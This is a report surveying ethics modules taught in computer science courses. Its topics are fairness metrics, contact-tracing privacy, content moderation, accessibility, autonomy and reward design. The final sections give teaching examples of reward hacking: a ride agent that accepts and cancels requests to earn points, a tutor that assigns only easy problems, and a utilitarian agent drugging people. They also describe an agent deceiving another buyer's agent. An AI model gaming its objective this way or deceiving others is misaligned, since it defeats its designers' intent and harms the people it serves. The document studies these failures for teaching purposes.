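Seven of Stanford's 43 entries mention language models, generative AI, chatbots, AI agents or the choice between open and closed models. They come from five courses, including introductory programming and product management. The entries have no dates, so the site doesn't show when teachers added them or what they replaced.

Most of the seven modules apply familiar questions to generative AI. A lecture on evaluating bias extends the topic to generative systems, including stereotypes and languages with little training data. In an assignment, students test a language model for bias and consider its effects on jobs and inequality. Programming students build a story game with generative AI, then reflect on the ethics of using it. The lecture on open-source AI covers a newer question, who should have access to a model, but its main themes are accountability and transparency.

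The reinforcement learning lectures are the exception. Stanford Embedded Ethics' *Reinforcement Learning* page discusses value alignment in the context of chatbots based on large language models. This new technology gives a module on goal specification an example that students already know.

Other organizations have also produced materials on generative AI. MIT OpenCourseWare (2025) lists two cases from winter 2024, one on generative AI in cosmology and one on how text-to-image models represent South Asia. Michigan State University's *Generative AI Ethics Module Design Sprint Workshops* describes a three-day workshop the university held in June 2025 to help people develop modules for undergraduate courses. The US National Science Foundation funded both the workshop and Harvard's work with nine Hispanic-serving institutions that are piloting ethics programs focused on AI.

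Some topics that seem new predate ChatGPT. Bemidji State University's *course listing of evaluations* has six modules suitable for a first computing course, including "Deep Fakes," facial recognition, personalized ads and college admissions algorithms. The collection appears to date from the early 2020s, so the deepfakes module was probably available before generative AI became widely popular.

In November 2025, the Harvard Gazette reported a new emphasis on the ethics of AI at Harvard. Comparing the modules it described with older ones shows that the change has been uneven. In spring 2019, students in a language processing course studied gender stereotypes in software that represents words as numbers (Acosta-Navas, 2023, *Bias and Stereotypes in Word-Embedding software*). In 2025, students in another language processing course discussed the responsibilities of companies that make chatbots.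 The advanced computer vision course moved from facial recognition in 2021 to deepfakes in the 2024–25 academic year.

Other courses kept their topics. Robotics students still discussed automation and jobs in 2025, as in the module listed in 2020. The systems security module was still about whether a company may hack its attackers. In CS50, Harvard's large introductory course, some of the new ethics questions in the problem sets were about accessibility and privacy.

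## What modules teach about fairness, privacy, content moderation, accessibility and autonomy

A topic code such as "fairness" or "privacy" only roughly describes what students do in class. In the modules with the fullest public materials, students first calculate or design something, and that work raises the ethical question. The public grading rules reward the quality of a student's reasons and don't require a particular conclusion.

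### Fairness

Stanford Embedded Ethics' *AI and Ethics* describes a module for the university's probability course. Students learn several definitions of fairness and apply them to algorithms that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The learning goals of *Ethics in ML*, an earlier lecture for the course by Piech and Creel, included recognizing hidden problems that affect groups protected by discrimination law and learning "how not to show up in a negative piece on the internet."

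Two of the definitions conflict. A predictor is *calibrated* if its scores match outcomes in every group. For example, about 60% of the people who get a risk score of 60% reoffend, whichever group they belong to. A predictor has *equal error rates* if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend who were labeled high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were labeled low-risk.

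Suppose group A and group B have 100 people each. In group A 50 people will reoffend, and in group B 20 will. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A predictor gives everyone a score of either 60% (high risk) or 10% (low risk), and it is calibrated:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high-risk label | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
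| People with a low-risk label | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, but among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than six times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk label.

Now suppose the designers switch to a predictor with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. In group A, it labels 40 of the 50 reoffenders and 10 of the 50 other people high risk. In group B, it labels 16 of the 20 reoffenders and 16 of the 80 others high risk. The error rates are equal, but people labeled high risk no longer reoffend at the same rate in both groups. In group A, 40 of 50 do (80%), and in group B, only 16 of 32 do (50%).

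No cleverer design would avoid the conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, and *m* the false negative rate. The predictor correctly labels a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the whole group high risk. For every *v* correct labels there are 1 − *v* wrong ones, so it wrongly labels a share *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that would not reoffend, gives:

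false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − *m*)

If predictions are calibrated and false negative rates are equal across two groups, each group's false positive rate is proportional to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's base rate. The false positive rates therefore differ whenever the base rates do. With base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, so group A's false positive rate would have to be four times group B's.

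A predictor can satisfy both definitions only if it is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. If it never wrongly labels anyone high-risk, *v* is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. But if it misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, a larger share of the people labelled low-risk in group A will reoffend, so the low-risk score is no longer calibrated.

Calvin University (2022) taught a version of this result in a course lecture, citing a 2017 paper by Chouldechova on recidivism prediction. The lecture's rule of thumb is to pick no more than two measures from a list that includes predictive parity (close to calibration here), equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal accuracy. This is slightly too strict, because the predictor with 20% error rates satisfies the last three. It is right about 80% of the people in each group, so its accuracy is equal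 too.

A theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, presented in a University of Toronto lecture on the recidivism-prediction software COMPAS, supports choosing calibration. Suppose every wrong detention and every wrong release does some harm. The rule with the lowest total expected harm applies one threshold to everyone's true probability of reoffending, whatever their group. Equalizing the false positive rates would mean deliberately making more mistakes about one group. The argument is strong if only the total matters, but weaker if it also matters who is harmed, since 32 of the 40 people whom the calibrated predictor wrongly labels high risk are in group A.

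In a Stanford assignment that builds on two machine learning methods from the course, students trace where bias enters a system, then apply and compare formal definitions of fairness. These include independence, which requires the same share of each group to be labeled high-risk, and separation, which requires equal error rates across groups. According to Stanford Embedded Ethics, students also consider issues that complicate these definitions, such as how a system treats people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

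The course's ethics lecture has since changed. Stanford CS109's *Ethics Probability* (2026) dates the latest one to May 29, 2026. Shin's slides for that lecture, *Ethics*, mostly cover how courts should treat probabilistic evidence. One example is the British case of Sally Clark, whose two babies died. The faulty argument against her squared the odds of a single cot death, about 1 in 8,500, to get about 1 in 72 million for two, as if the deaths were independent. Shin also discusses why convicting an innocent person might be worse than freeing a guilty one, which bears on how to weigh false positives against false negatives. But the slides don't compare error rates between groups, so a student who took the course in 2026 may not have seen the conflict that the repository entry describes.

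In Toronto's vaccine distribution module, students consider whether the plan that delivers the most doses is also fair.

### Privacy

Toronto's contact tracing module is for first-year programming students, who are learning to represent data as a graph. Each person is a point, and a line joins two people who were close to each other at about the same time. If someone tests positive for COVID-19, the system follows the lines to find whom to warn.

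The students then consider how to make the system more powerful. *Beyond Code* (Majedi, 2023), a later version that one of the module's developers made for the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggests finding crowded gatherings, infected areas and likely "super spreaders". All of these require more data, so students get a table with each person's name, location, arrival time and departure time, and see what else they can work out from it.

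Location records can reveal personal details that nobody entered into the system. Mike arrived at location B shortly before 2 a.m. and left at 7:30, so B is probably Mike's home. Mike then spent 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. at location C, probably a workplace. Earlier, Mike had been at location A with three other people. One of them, Ahmed, was there before the others and stayed until morning, so Ahmed probably lives there and hosted a party. Tiana went from A to B and stayed the night, so Tiana and Mike may be a couple.

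In the next activity, from the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 1*, each group of students gets one of three fictional stakeholders, people whom the app would affect:

- Mike, an international student, walks dogs for money without a work permit. The job brings a risk of infection, but the app could also expose the illegal work and lead to deportation.
- Serge is gay and has not told his disapproving family. Location records could reveal visits to a boyfriend, whose chronic illness makes COVID-19 especially dangerous.
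- Afet volunteers with homeless people and needs to know about any exposure to the virus, but distrusts companies that reuse personal data.

Each group decides whether its stakeholder would care more about privacy or public health, and which details in the biography explain why. The biographies include reasons for both answers, so students can't decide just by labeling someone a villain or a victim.

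For homework in a University of Toronto module, students write a paragraph of 100 to 200 words about a new stakeholder. They choose between Jingyi, a lonely care home resident targeted by an identity theft scam, and Olufemi, a hospital doctor who fears having to ration ventilators. Marks range from 0 to 2. For full marks, students must write a proper paragraph that takes a definite position, on either side, and supports it with details from the case.

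The second part of the module shows that a different design can protect privacy. Each phone stores only the random keys of nearby phones and the times of contact. In an exercise from the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 2*, students draw the graph from the records of two phones. They can still tell whom to notify, but not where anyone was or who was at a party. The drawback is that health officials can't use the data to locate outbreaks or do much research.

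Students then choose between two apps. App A tracks location by GPS, keeps the data permanently for health research and shares it with the police to enforce social distancing. App B records only contacts between phones and deletes them after two weeks. In the homework, which the University of Toronto also publishes, students defend their choice to both Afet and Olufemi. They must connect features of the app to each person's situation and admit what the app doesn't give that person. This is harder than the first homework because students have to justify their choice to someone who would have preferred the other app.

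Horton and colleagues evaluated the two parts together in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022). Somerset summarizes the design in *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*. In winter 2021, students in a second programming course had the modules in weeks 8 and 12, with a writing activity worth 1% of their grade. Students in a different second programming course, which had no ethics modules, were the control group. At the start and end of the study, both groups answered the same six survey questions about their interest in the ethics of technology and their confidence in dealing with it, for a maximum score of 42.

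| | Modules (217 students) | No modules (624 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| Average score after | 32.4 | 28.2 |
| Change | +4.3 | +0.3 |

The final gap of about four points is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a sizable effect for so little teaching. Students also rated the modules highly, averaging 20.2 out of 25 on questions about whether the teaching met its goals. One goal was for students to feel safe sharing their opinions. Assigning students stakeholders to represent was meant to help, since they could argue for someone else's view without revealing their own.

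Horton and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random. Women made up 24% of the students who had the modules and 38% of the control group, and 6% of the module group and 15% of the control group were the first in their families to go beyond secondary school. The nearly equal starting scores make these differences less worrying, but the two courses may have differed in other ways that affected the final scores. The survey also relied on students' own reports, and students can become more confident about spotting ethical problems without getting better at it. In early 2021 contact tracing was part of students' daily lives, so a less topical module might have a smaller effect.

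Two later studies from the same program, both listed by the University of Toronto, looked at longer-term effects. The 2023 study found that a modest number of modules over a degree may be enough to keep students' attitudes and confidence high, and that adding more doesn't necessarily help. The 2024 study's results suggested that modules helped students recognize and handle ethical issues in industry and research placements. Its abstract is cautious and includes a call for further assessment. Horton was more definite in a University of Toronto article, describing the results as evidence that students "are better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work."

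Embedded EthiCS @ Harvard (2023) describes a 2020–21 Harvard session that also used contact tracing. It opened with a fictional app called COVID-TRACE PLUS, which installs itself on every smartphone, requires a daily health update and sends an infected person's full name to every user who came within 15 feet. Most people would find this app intrusive, and students work out what is wrong with it, whereas Toronto's students discover the privacy problem in a system that seemed harmless. The Harvard session then moved to real cases, including the Strava fitness app and US military bases.

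### Content moderation

Stanford's course on the principles of AI has an assignment on toxicity classifiers, which predict whether an online comment is toxic so that human moderators can review it. Because toxic comments often attack people for their identity, a classifier can learn to treat any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. It may then flag a harmless comment from someone who mentions being a woman or belonging to a minority.

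A Stanford CS221 assignment uses 200 invented comments, half of them toxic. Ninety of the toxic comments and 10 of the nontoxic ones mention a demographic identity. "Toxic" words such as "sucks" appear in 70 of the toxic comments and 30 of the nontoxic ones, including a remark that a hummingbird "sucks nectar from the flower". Students compare two simple classifiers, D, which flags every comment that mentions an identity, and T, which flags every comment that contains a toxic word.

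For each classifier, students calculate the average loss, which here is just the share of comments it gets wrong. They then divide the comments into four groups and calculate the loss for each. The *maximum group loss* is the loss for whichever group fares worst. The answers work out as follows:

| Group | Comments | D's mistakes | T's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions an identity | 90 | 0 (0%) | 27 (30%) |
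| Toxic, no identity | 10 | 10 (100%) | 3 (30%) |
| Not toxic, mentions an identity | 10 | 10 (100%) | 3 (30%) |
| Not toxic, no identity | 90 | 0 (0%) | 27 (30%) |
| All comments | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |

Classifier D has a lower average loss than classifier T, 10% against 30%. But its maximum group loss is 100%, against 30% for T, because it wrongly flags every harmless comment that mentions an identity. A company that looked only at the average would choose D, and its moderators would have to review "I'm a woman in computer science!" but not "Stanford sucks!"

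Stanford CS221 also teaches maximum group loss as a training objective. One lecture example fits a straight line through the origin to six data points, two from group A and four from group B. A line with a slope of 1 fits group B perfectly but gives group A a loss of 22.5. The average loss is 7.5 because group B has more points. Raising the slope to about 1.6 brings both groups' losses to about 14.6, the lowest possible maximum for such a line. This cuts group A's loss by about a third but nearly doubles the average loss.

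After the calculations, students decide which classifier they would deploy on a real platform and defend the choice in two to four sentences. They can appeal to one of four principles:

- **Utilitarianism:** produce the greatest total or average benefit.
- **Prioritarianism:** do the same, but give extra weight to people who are worse off.
- **The difference principle:** make the worst-off people as well off as possible, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.
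- **Avoiding compounded injustice:** don't put a group at a disadvantage if it has already faced discrimination.

Students can also use their own principle if they define it and link to a source. In a 2023 version of the assignment, Stanford CS221 students had to argue for minimizing average loss and then for minimizing maximum group loss. That version is probably the better exercise, because students who only have to defend one side can stop once they find a principle that fits their first reaction.

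Utilitarianism corresponds only loosely to average loss, as does the difference principle to maximum group loss. Utilitarianism concerns people's well-being, while average loss counts mistakes, so a utilitarian could choose classifier T if being silenced for mentioning one's identity does much more harm than reading an insult.

Finally, students consider who should decide which comments in the training data count as toxic: paid crowd workers, social scientists, users who rate comments, or users who deliberate about community standards. This matters because the loss only measures how much the classifier disagrees with those labels. Students also choose what the classifier should optimize, which comes close to goal specification. But they choose between two stated objectives, mainly on grounds of fairness, and don't consider whether a system might satisfy its objective in a way nobody intended.

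Harvard's modules on moderation focus more on free speech. By March 2020, the module list that Explore AI Ethics copied included "Facebook, Fake News, and the Ethics of Censorship". A 2020–21 module, documented by Embedded EthiCS @ Harvard (2023), covers GROVER, a program that can detect computer-generated fake news. Students discuss whether a social media platform should use it to block such stories from being posted.

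The module borrows two principles from the ethics of war. Bystander immunity protects people who are not responsible for a threat from being harmed by efforts to stop it. Necessity forbids using more force than is needed to stop the threat. By this reasoning, blocking a story would be hard to justify if a warning label worked as well, and a user who shared the story in good faith might be protected as a bystander. Students then look for uses of the detector other than censorship. Even if the detector were perfectly accurate, the platform would still have to decide what it should do with the results.

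The following year's version added practice in moderating. Students read part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, then acted as users posting on social media and as moderators judging individual posts, before they considered automating the decisions. Embedded EthiCS @ Harvard (2023) explains that labeling individual cases helps students form general principles for censorship. The order is useful because programmers see how much judgment moderation involves before they try to write rules for it.

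Two other Harvard modules connect fake news to wider questions. *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere* (Magnani and Kennedy, 2023), for the introductory course CS50, explains why people consider fake news, hate speech and polarization threats to democracy. CS50's *Guest Lecture* contrasts the older public sphere, in which a few organizations supplied the news, with one in which anyone can post. *Moral Responsibility and Social Networks* (Entwistle, 2024) describes a spring 2023 module for a programming course. One of its tags is "intervening agents", the philosophers' term for people whose choices come between an action and its result. They make it harder to assign blame for a false story, because it spreads only if users decide to share it.

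### Accessibility

Toronto's accessibility module is for second-year students of software design. Coyne and Shorser start with two ways of understanding disability. On the medical model, disability comes from a person's body or mind, and the remedy is to treat or compensate for the impairment. On the social model, it comes largely from surroundings designed for people without the impairment. If a blind person can't use a website, the problem is the person's vision on the medical model and the website's design on the social model.

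Students apply the models to software features, such as dark mode, and to general approaches, such as universal design, which aims to make products usable by as many people as possible without adaptation. A designer who follows the medical model may add a special mode for a particular impairment, while one who follows the social model is more likely to change the main design.

After a second class on the legal and professional duty to make software accessible, students write an accessibility report that connects the ethics to their own program. But the report can include hypothetical features, so a student can write a good one without making the program more accessible.

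The module may still influence some students' later work. One former student told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which helps run the program, about adding accessibility features during an internship "out of my own pocket when it was not called for." The institute selected the comment for its own page, so the student's experience may not be typical.

Other modules introduce accessibility earlier in the design process. *Making Programming Inclusive*, a fall 2019 Harvard module for students of programming languages and human-computer interaction, teaches that inclusive design has two objectives, to make products that people of all backgrounds can use and to draw on those people's own expertise (Wade, 2023). Stanford's students of human-computer interaction reflect on which users they chose to interview, what accommodations they made for them, and whom their proposed solution might exclude.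 Changes take little work at that stage, whereas Toronto's students write their report when the project is nearly finished.

### Autonomy

"Autonomy" can mean a user's ability to make choices without someone else manipulating them, or a machine's ability to act without a person directing each step. A survey that used one code for both meanings would group modules about video games with modules about self-driving cars.

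Toronto's game design module is about the user's autonomy. The computer scientist teaches techniques for keeping players interested, including immersion, challenge and gameplay loops (repeated cycles of action and reward). The examples become more provocative and end with operant conditioning, the use of rewards to reinforce behavior. After the planted philosopher interrupts, the class discusses two questions from Coyne and Engels: how fun differs from addiction, and what limits designers should set for themselves when the same techniques produce both.

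The first question is difficult because the obvious measures don't distinguish enjoyment from compulsion. Someone who plays for six hours may be enjoying the game or may be unable to stop. If the difference is whether players would endorse their behavior on reflection, designers can't infer it from the hours played. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, students also explore remedies such as different reward structures and automatic turn-offs. Students could add either to their own games, which makes the discussion practical. Toronto's modules on humanlike chatbots and misleading charts also concern manipulation, but of users' beliefs more than their habits.

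Modules on self-driving cars are about the machine's autonomy. In a Stanford assignment, students build a virtual sensor system that tracks nearby cars from noisy readings, then consider the ethics of deploying such technology. The Stanford Embedded Ethics entry lists three concerns: the sensors could be used for surveillance, the technology could serve harmful purposes as well as the intended ones (dual use), and companies could carry out risky work in places with weaker protections (ethics dumping). These concerns depend little on the car making its own decisions; for example, the same sensors on a car with a human driver would also raise the surveillance problem.

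Other exercises focus on the decisions autonomous systems make. Students at Northeastern discuss the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They also analyze the stakeholders and write a graded analysis of the values involved, as *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* describes. Outside the big programs, EthicalCS's *Ethical Reflection Modules for CS 1* includes two assignments by Evan Peck of Bucknell University for a first programming course. In one, students write code that represents a person so that a self-driving car can make life-or-death decisions. In the other, they program a disaster-relief robot to choose whom to save first.

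Peck's assignments make an abstract problem hard to avoid. To represent a person in code, a student has to decide whether to include characteristics such as age, which could then determine who lives in the car assignment. The programming skills involved are basic, with data types for the car and if-then conditions for the robot.

In these exercises, the car or robot acts on its own, but its autonomy is limited because a person chose its priorities. Students consider which priorities to choose and assume that the machine will apply them faithfully. They don't examine what happens if the machine learns different priorities or if people can't override it, which are the questions that connect a machine's autonomy to loss of control.

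### The shared pattern

In most of these modules, students face a design choice that they could make themselves, that would affect people they can identify, and that sets one value against another.

| Module | Design choice | People affected | Values in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism prediction | Which definition of fairness to satisfy | Defendants in each group | Consistent scores and equal error rates |
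| Contact tracing | What data to store, and for how long | App users and hospital patients | Privacy and public health |
| Toxicity classifier | Which loss to minimize | People who post comments | Overall accuracy and protection of the worst-off group |
| Software accessibility | Which features to include | Users with disabilities | Access and development effort |
| Game addiction | How to reward players | Players | Engagement and self-control |

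In a CS50 mini-module by Cochran at Harvard, students work for a company whose voice assistant often fails to recognize its wake word, especially when users have accents, and sometimes switches on by accident. The company plans to record short pieces of speech so reviewers can find the cause, and students choose how to store the recordings. A linked list, which keeps items in a chain, is quicker to develop but stores whole phrases, which is worse for privacy. A trie, which branches like a tree, would split the speech into syllables and make speakers harder to identify, but it takes longer to develop, so people with accents would wait longer for an assistant that works.

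Students first choose on technical grounds, weighing development time against running speed. They then reconsider the choice in the same scenario, this time also taking privacy and accessibility into account. The University of Toronto builds each module around such a "natural pairing" of technical and ethical concepts.

Some modules fit less well than others. The accessibility module has the weakest conflict in the table, because the duty to make software accessible is widely accepted and the main obstacle is effort. Work and automation fit poorly for a different reason. In Stanford's assignment on AI and society, students can identify workers who might lose their jobs to a language model, but how many do depends mostly on employers and governments, not on any setting in the model that a student could change.

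Employees may not be free to make the design choices that students can make in class. In The Harvard Crimson, a student described writing a 400-word essay for an ethics module in CS 51, a programming course. The student answered that one should avoid any design choice with a foreseeable harmful outcome, but thought this too obvious to be worth writing. The student still didn't know how to foresee the harm, or whether to refuse, protest or quit if a manager at Facebook ordered a harmful algorithm. Toronto's game design module addresses part of this problem by ending with both instructors discussing the complexities of raising ethical concerns at work.

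## Modules on objectives, reward functions and value alignment

Few modules in the repositories cover goal specification, but Toronto, Harvard and Stanford all teach it, and Stanford has taught more of it than its repository lists. Some of these modules are about whose interests an AI system should serve. Others are about how a system can follow its stated objective exactly and still not do what its designers meant, which is the problem behind reward hacking.

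### How an agent learns from a reward function

In reinforcement learning, the program in training (the agent) repeatedly observes a situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). Its policy is the rule that links each state to an action. At first the actions are close to random. When an action brings more reward than usual, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent takes that action more often in similar states. The algorithm usually aims for the largest total over time, with later rewards counting for less:

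total = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the first reward, *r*₂ is the second, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. The formula includes only as much of the designers' purpose as they managed to put into the rewards.

Brunskill (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning and Reward*, gave Stanford students an example of how a reward function can go wrong. An AI tutor teaches a student who starts out knowing neither addition nor subtraction, and subtraction is harder. The tutor gets +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. Suppose the student soon gets 90% of addition problems right but only 30% of subtraction problems. An addition problem then earns the tutor 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, and a subtraction problem earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The tutor would learn to assign addition indefinitely, and the student might never learn to subtract.

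Another of Brunskill's slides shows, perhaps by accident, how easy it is to write the wrong reward. The title describes a robot learning to unload a dishwasher, but the robot gets +1 when all the dishes are in the dishwasher. The slide comes from an ordinary lecture in the reinforcement learning course, not an ethics module, so it doesn't belong in the tallies.

The tutor's reward uses right answers as a proxy for learning. In a normal classroom the proxy works fairly well, because students who have learned more usually get more answers right. But training selects for whatever policy produces the most right answers, and it is easier to get them by asking simple questions than by teaching, so a proxy that was accurate before training can become misleading afterward.

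### One ride-pricing system, two questions

Donohue's ride-price case can illustrate both kinds of problem. Suppose a company trains an agent to set prices and send out cars, and the agent could end up with either of two policies. The numbers are invented and measure how much each group of riders benefits:

| | City-center riders | Suburban riders | Total benefit | Smaller benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
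| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Policy B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

If the reward is the total benefit, training favors policy A, by 12 to 11. But if the reward is the benefit to whichever group gets less, training favors policy B, by 5 to 2. Philosophers call the second rule *maximin*, because it makes the minimum as large as possible.

The company could also compromise by scoring each policy as the total benefit plus *w* times the smaller benefit. Policy A then scores 12 + 2*w* and policy B scores 11 + 5*w*, so the agent picks policy B whenever *w* is more than 1/3. The company can't determine from ride data what *w* should be.

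Maximin is also ambiguous, since the group that gains least from the system may not be the group that is worst off in life. Suppose the suburban riders are wealthy and start at a well-being of 20, while the city-center riders start at 0. Policy A raises the city-center riders to 10 and policy B raises them only to 6, so a company that gave priority to the worst off in society would now choose policy A.

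In each of these cases, the agent does what its designers chose, and the designers have to decide whose interests count (the *interests question*).

Now suppose the company wants to carry as many people as possible, and it gives the agent one point for each ride it accepts. Completing a ride takes a car 20 minutes, while accepting a request and canceling it takes one minute. Early in training, the agent sometimes cancels by chance, which frees the car to accept another request sooner. Policies with more cancellations earn more points, so training reinforces them. A car that only accepts and cancels requests carries nobody but earns 60 points an hour, compared with 3 for a car that completes its rides.

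Here, the company, the drivers and both groups of riders all lose. The *intent question* is whether training on the reward produces what the designers meant. A maximin reward based on accepted rides would only spread the cancellations evenly, so caring more about the suburbs wouldn't help. The company could also count completed rides perfectly and still not know how to divide its cars between the two groups.

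The obvious fix is to reward completed rides, but then a car could earn 12 points an hour from five-minute trips and only 3 from longer ones, so people who needed a ride to the airport might wait a long time. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the company meant by "as many people as possible", so designers may have to answer both questions at once.

### Toronto's recommender module

In fall 2021, the computer scientist Roger Grosse taught the first half of Toronto's recommender module and the philosopher Steven Coyne taught the second. The students had just learned to predict film ratings. A social media feed is harder to design because people rarely rate posts, so designers have to infer what users like from their behavior.

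Grosse first discussed clicks, using a diagram from research on search engines. A user examines an item, clicks on it if it looks attractive, and only then finds out whether it is good. The designers want to know whether the user is satisfied, but they must infer this from behavior such as the click, which is better evidence about the headline than about the article. Suppose 100 people see each of two headlines. The first gets 40 clicks, and 10 of those readers like the article. The second gets 20 clicks, and 16 of those readers like the article. A system that optimizes for clicks will promote the first, though the second satisfies more people.

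Coyne and Grosse then used Facebook's history to show the side effects of different measures. Optimizing for likes and clicks led to clickbait. Optimizing for reading and watching time favored professional content over ordinary users' posts. In 2017, Facebook began to reward comments and emoji reactions, and the most successful political posts were polarizing. Some political parties deliberately made their messages much more negative. Facebook eventually reversed the change for health and politics. People comment on posts that anger them as well as posts they value, so a comment is not necessarily a better sign of value than a click, even though it takes more effort.

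Many companies also track engagement, or how often or how intensively people use a product. Gmail, for example, measured the percentage of active users who had visited on at least five days in the past week. As far as Grosse knew, companies did not train algorithms directly on engagement but used it to evaluate changes to the system. A feed could still drift toward maximizing engagement, because the company would keep the changes that raised it.

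The 2021 slides also cover the fact that a recommender gets data only on the posts it shows. If it never shows someone a post about astronomy, it has no data showing whether that person would have liked one. The summer 2026 version of Coyne and Grosse's module drops this topic and adds a short segment on large generative models. It also has an exercise in which a billionaire has bought Reddit, fired half the employees and demanded as much engagement and profit as possible. Students first design for this questionable objective by listing at least three changes to the feed. They leave a second column empty for later, presumably for the problems each change might cause.

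In the ethics half of the module, students judge several hypothetical recommenders and vote on whether the problems amount to harm to others or manipulation. They finish by evaluating one of three remedies that Coyne and Grosse suggest: user controls, payments for user data, or measures of "well-being". Controls let users correct the feed themselves, and payments would compensate them for their data. Only a well-being measure would replace the feed's objective, and it would be another proxy.

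If Facebook wanted satisfied users and chose poor measures of satisfaction, its history is mainly about the intent question. If it wanted profit, the measures may have worked well, and the history is about whose interests the company ignored. The slides fit the first reading better, since Grosse told students that Facebook had found these harms and worked to fix them. Either way, students learn how a real system behaved after its designers changed what it optimized.

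### Harvard's reinforcement learning module

Harvard's fall 2022 module was for a new course. Donohue explains in *CS 184* that a general machine learning module would also have suited the course, but that reward functions are distinctive to reinforcement learning, whose systems choose actions instead of only providing information. Students read short excerpts from Rawls on giving priority to the least well off. They also read news articles about Uber's wheelchair-accessible vehicles and about higher Uber and Lyft prices in non-white areas.

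After a short introduction to reward functions, students discussed in groups what to consider when setting ride prices. They then learned Rawls's view and applied maximin to the same case. For homework, they wrote a paragraph of five to seven sentences as part of a regular problem set. They chose one concept, argued for or against including it in a just utility function, and explained whether the least well off would do better under a different function. They could ignore complications such as competitors' prices and shareholders' demands.

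Donohue lists recognizing the importance of a "good / correct" reward function as the module's first goal. "Correct" could include the intent question, but the other goals, the readings and the homework all concern the interests question. In the constructed example, this would mean that students learn to choose between policies A and B but don't learn about accepting and canceling.

The case was also imaginary. Ride-hailing apps used machine learning but not yet reinforcement learning, so Donohue invented an app that used it. The approach mostly worked, but Donohue found it crucial to give students specific states and actions, because the discussion became too abstract without them. No agent was trained, so nobody could see what the proposed rewards would produce.

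A set of undated slides from a later version, Harvard's *Designing Reward Functions*, follows that advice. The states include demand, traffic and the current price, and the actions are matching drivers with customers and setting a new price. Students consider four possible objectives:

- maximize the money paid to the company
- maximize the money paid to drivers per hour
- maximize the number of rides provided per hour
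- minimize the total distance traveled per day

For each objective, students discuss whose interests it favors, whose it ignores and how it might affect society. They then write and justify their own reward function. The slides suggest three principles: improve the lives of the least well-off, maximize the total benefit to society, or aim for equal marginal gains.

An agent could meet the last objective on the list, minimizing the distance traveled, by never sending out a car. This flaw has little to do with whose interests count. Students might notice it themselves, but the discussion questions don't point them toward it.

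The slides end with a reward that gives equal weight to the company's earnings, the drivers' earnings and the number of rides per hour. Equal weights don't give the three equal influence, because dollars and rides are different units. Suppose a price rise brings in $40 more an hour for the company and its drivers combined but cuts rides from 20 to 10 an hour. The reward goes up by 30, so an agent would learn to raise the price. Problems like this one may come up in Harvard's closing discussion, where students consider how an outcome might have happened, whether it could happen in their own algorithm, and how to prevent it. This intent question gets much less time than the interests question.

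### Stanford's lectures on value alignment

Stanford's two 45-minute lectures are about what "value-aligned" should mean. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026) defines the problem as designing AI agents that do what we really want, and gives four interpretations of that phrase: what the user intends, what the user prefers, what is in the user's best interest, and what is morally right.

One of Hu's cases, a personal agent that buys concert tickets at the best price, can show how the four differ. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest pair. The agent follows the user's *intentions* if it buys that pair. But if the seats are at opposite ends of the hall and the user would rather pay $10 more to sit with a friend, buying them doesn't satisfy the user's *preferences*. If the user is deep in debt, it may be in the user's *best interest* not to go. If the agent gets a low price by deceiving another buyer's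 agent, it may serve the user well and still act *wrongly*.

Hu also describes what could happen if everyone had such an agent. Each agent might serve its own user faithfully, but together they could cause faster competition, price spikes and unequal advantages. No agent's objective would be faulty from its user's point of view, so the interests question remains even after designers solve the intent question for each user.

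*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a widespread view that an AI system serving one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and one serving several people should do the same for their combined preferences. It connects this view with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a system's outputs guide its training. Stanford's list is broader because preferences are only one of the possible targets it includes.

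The second lecture covers two strategies for making an agent moral. In one, the top-down approach, designers write moral principles into the agent, for example through the reward function. They first have to decide which principles are correct. Utilitarianism doesn't account for how happiness is distributed or for people's rights. A list of everyday rules, such as "don't lie" and "keep promises", doesn't settle conflicts between rules or exceptions to them.

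Hu warns of moral "reward hacking", in which a badly specified moral principle leads to surprising bad behavior. Students try to think of an unexpected way for a utilitarian agent to maximize total happiness, such as drugging everyone into contentment. The exercise connects the lecture's two subjects well, because even designers who agreed that happiness was the right goal would still have to specify it correctly.

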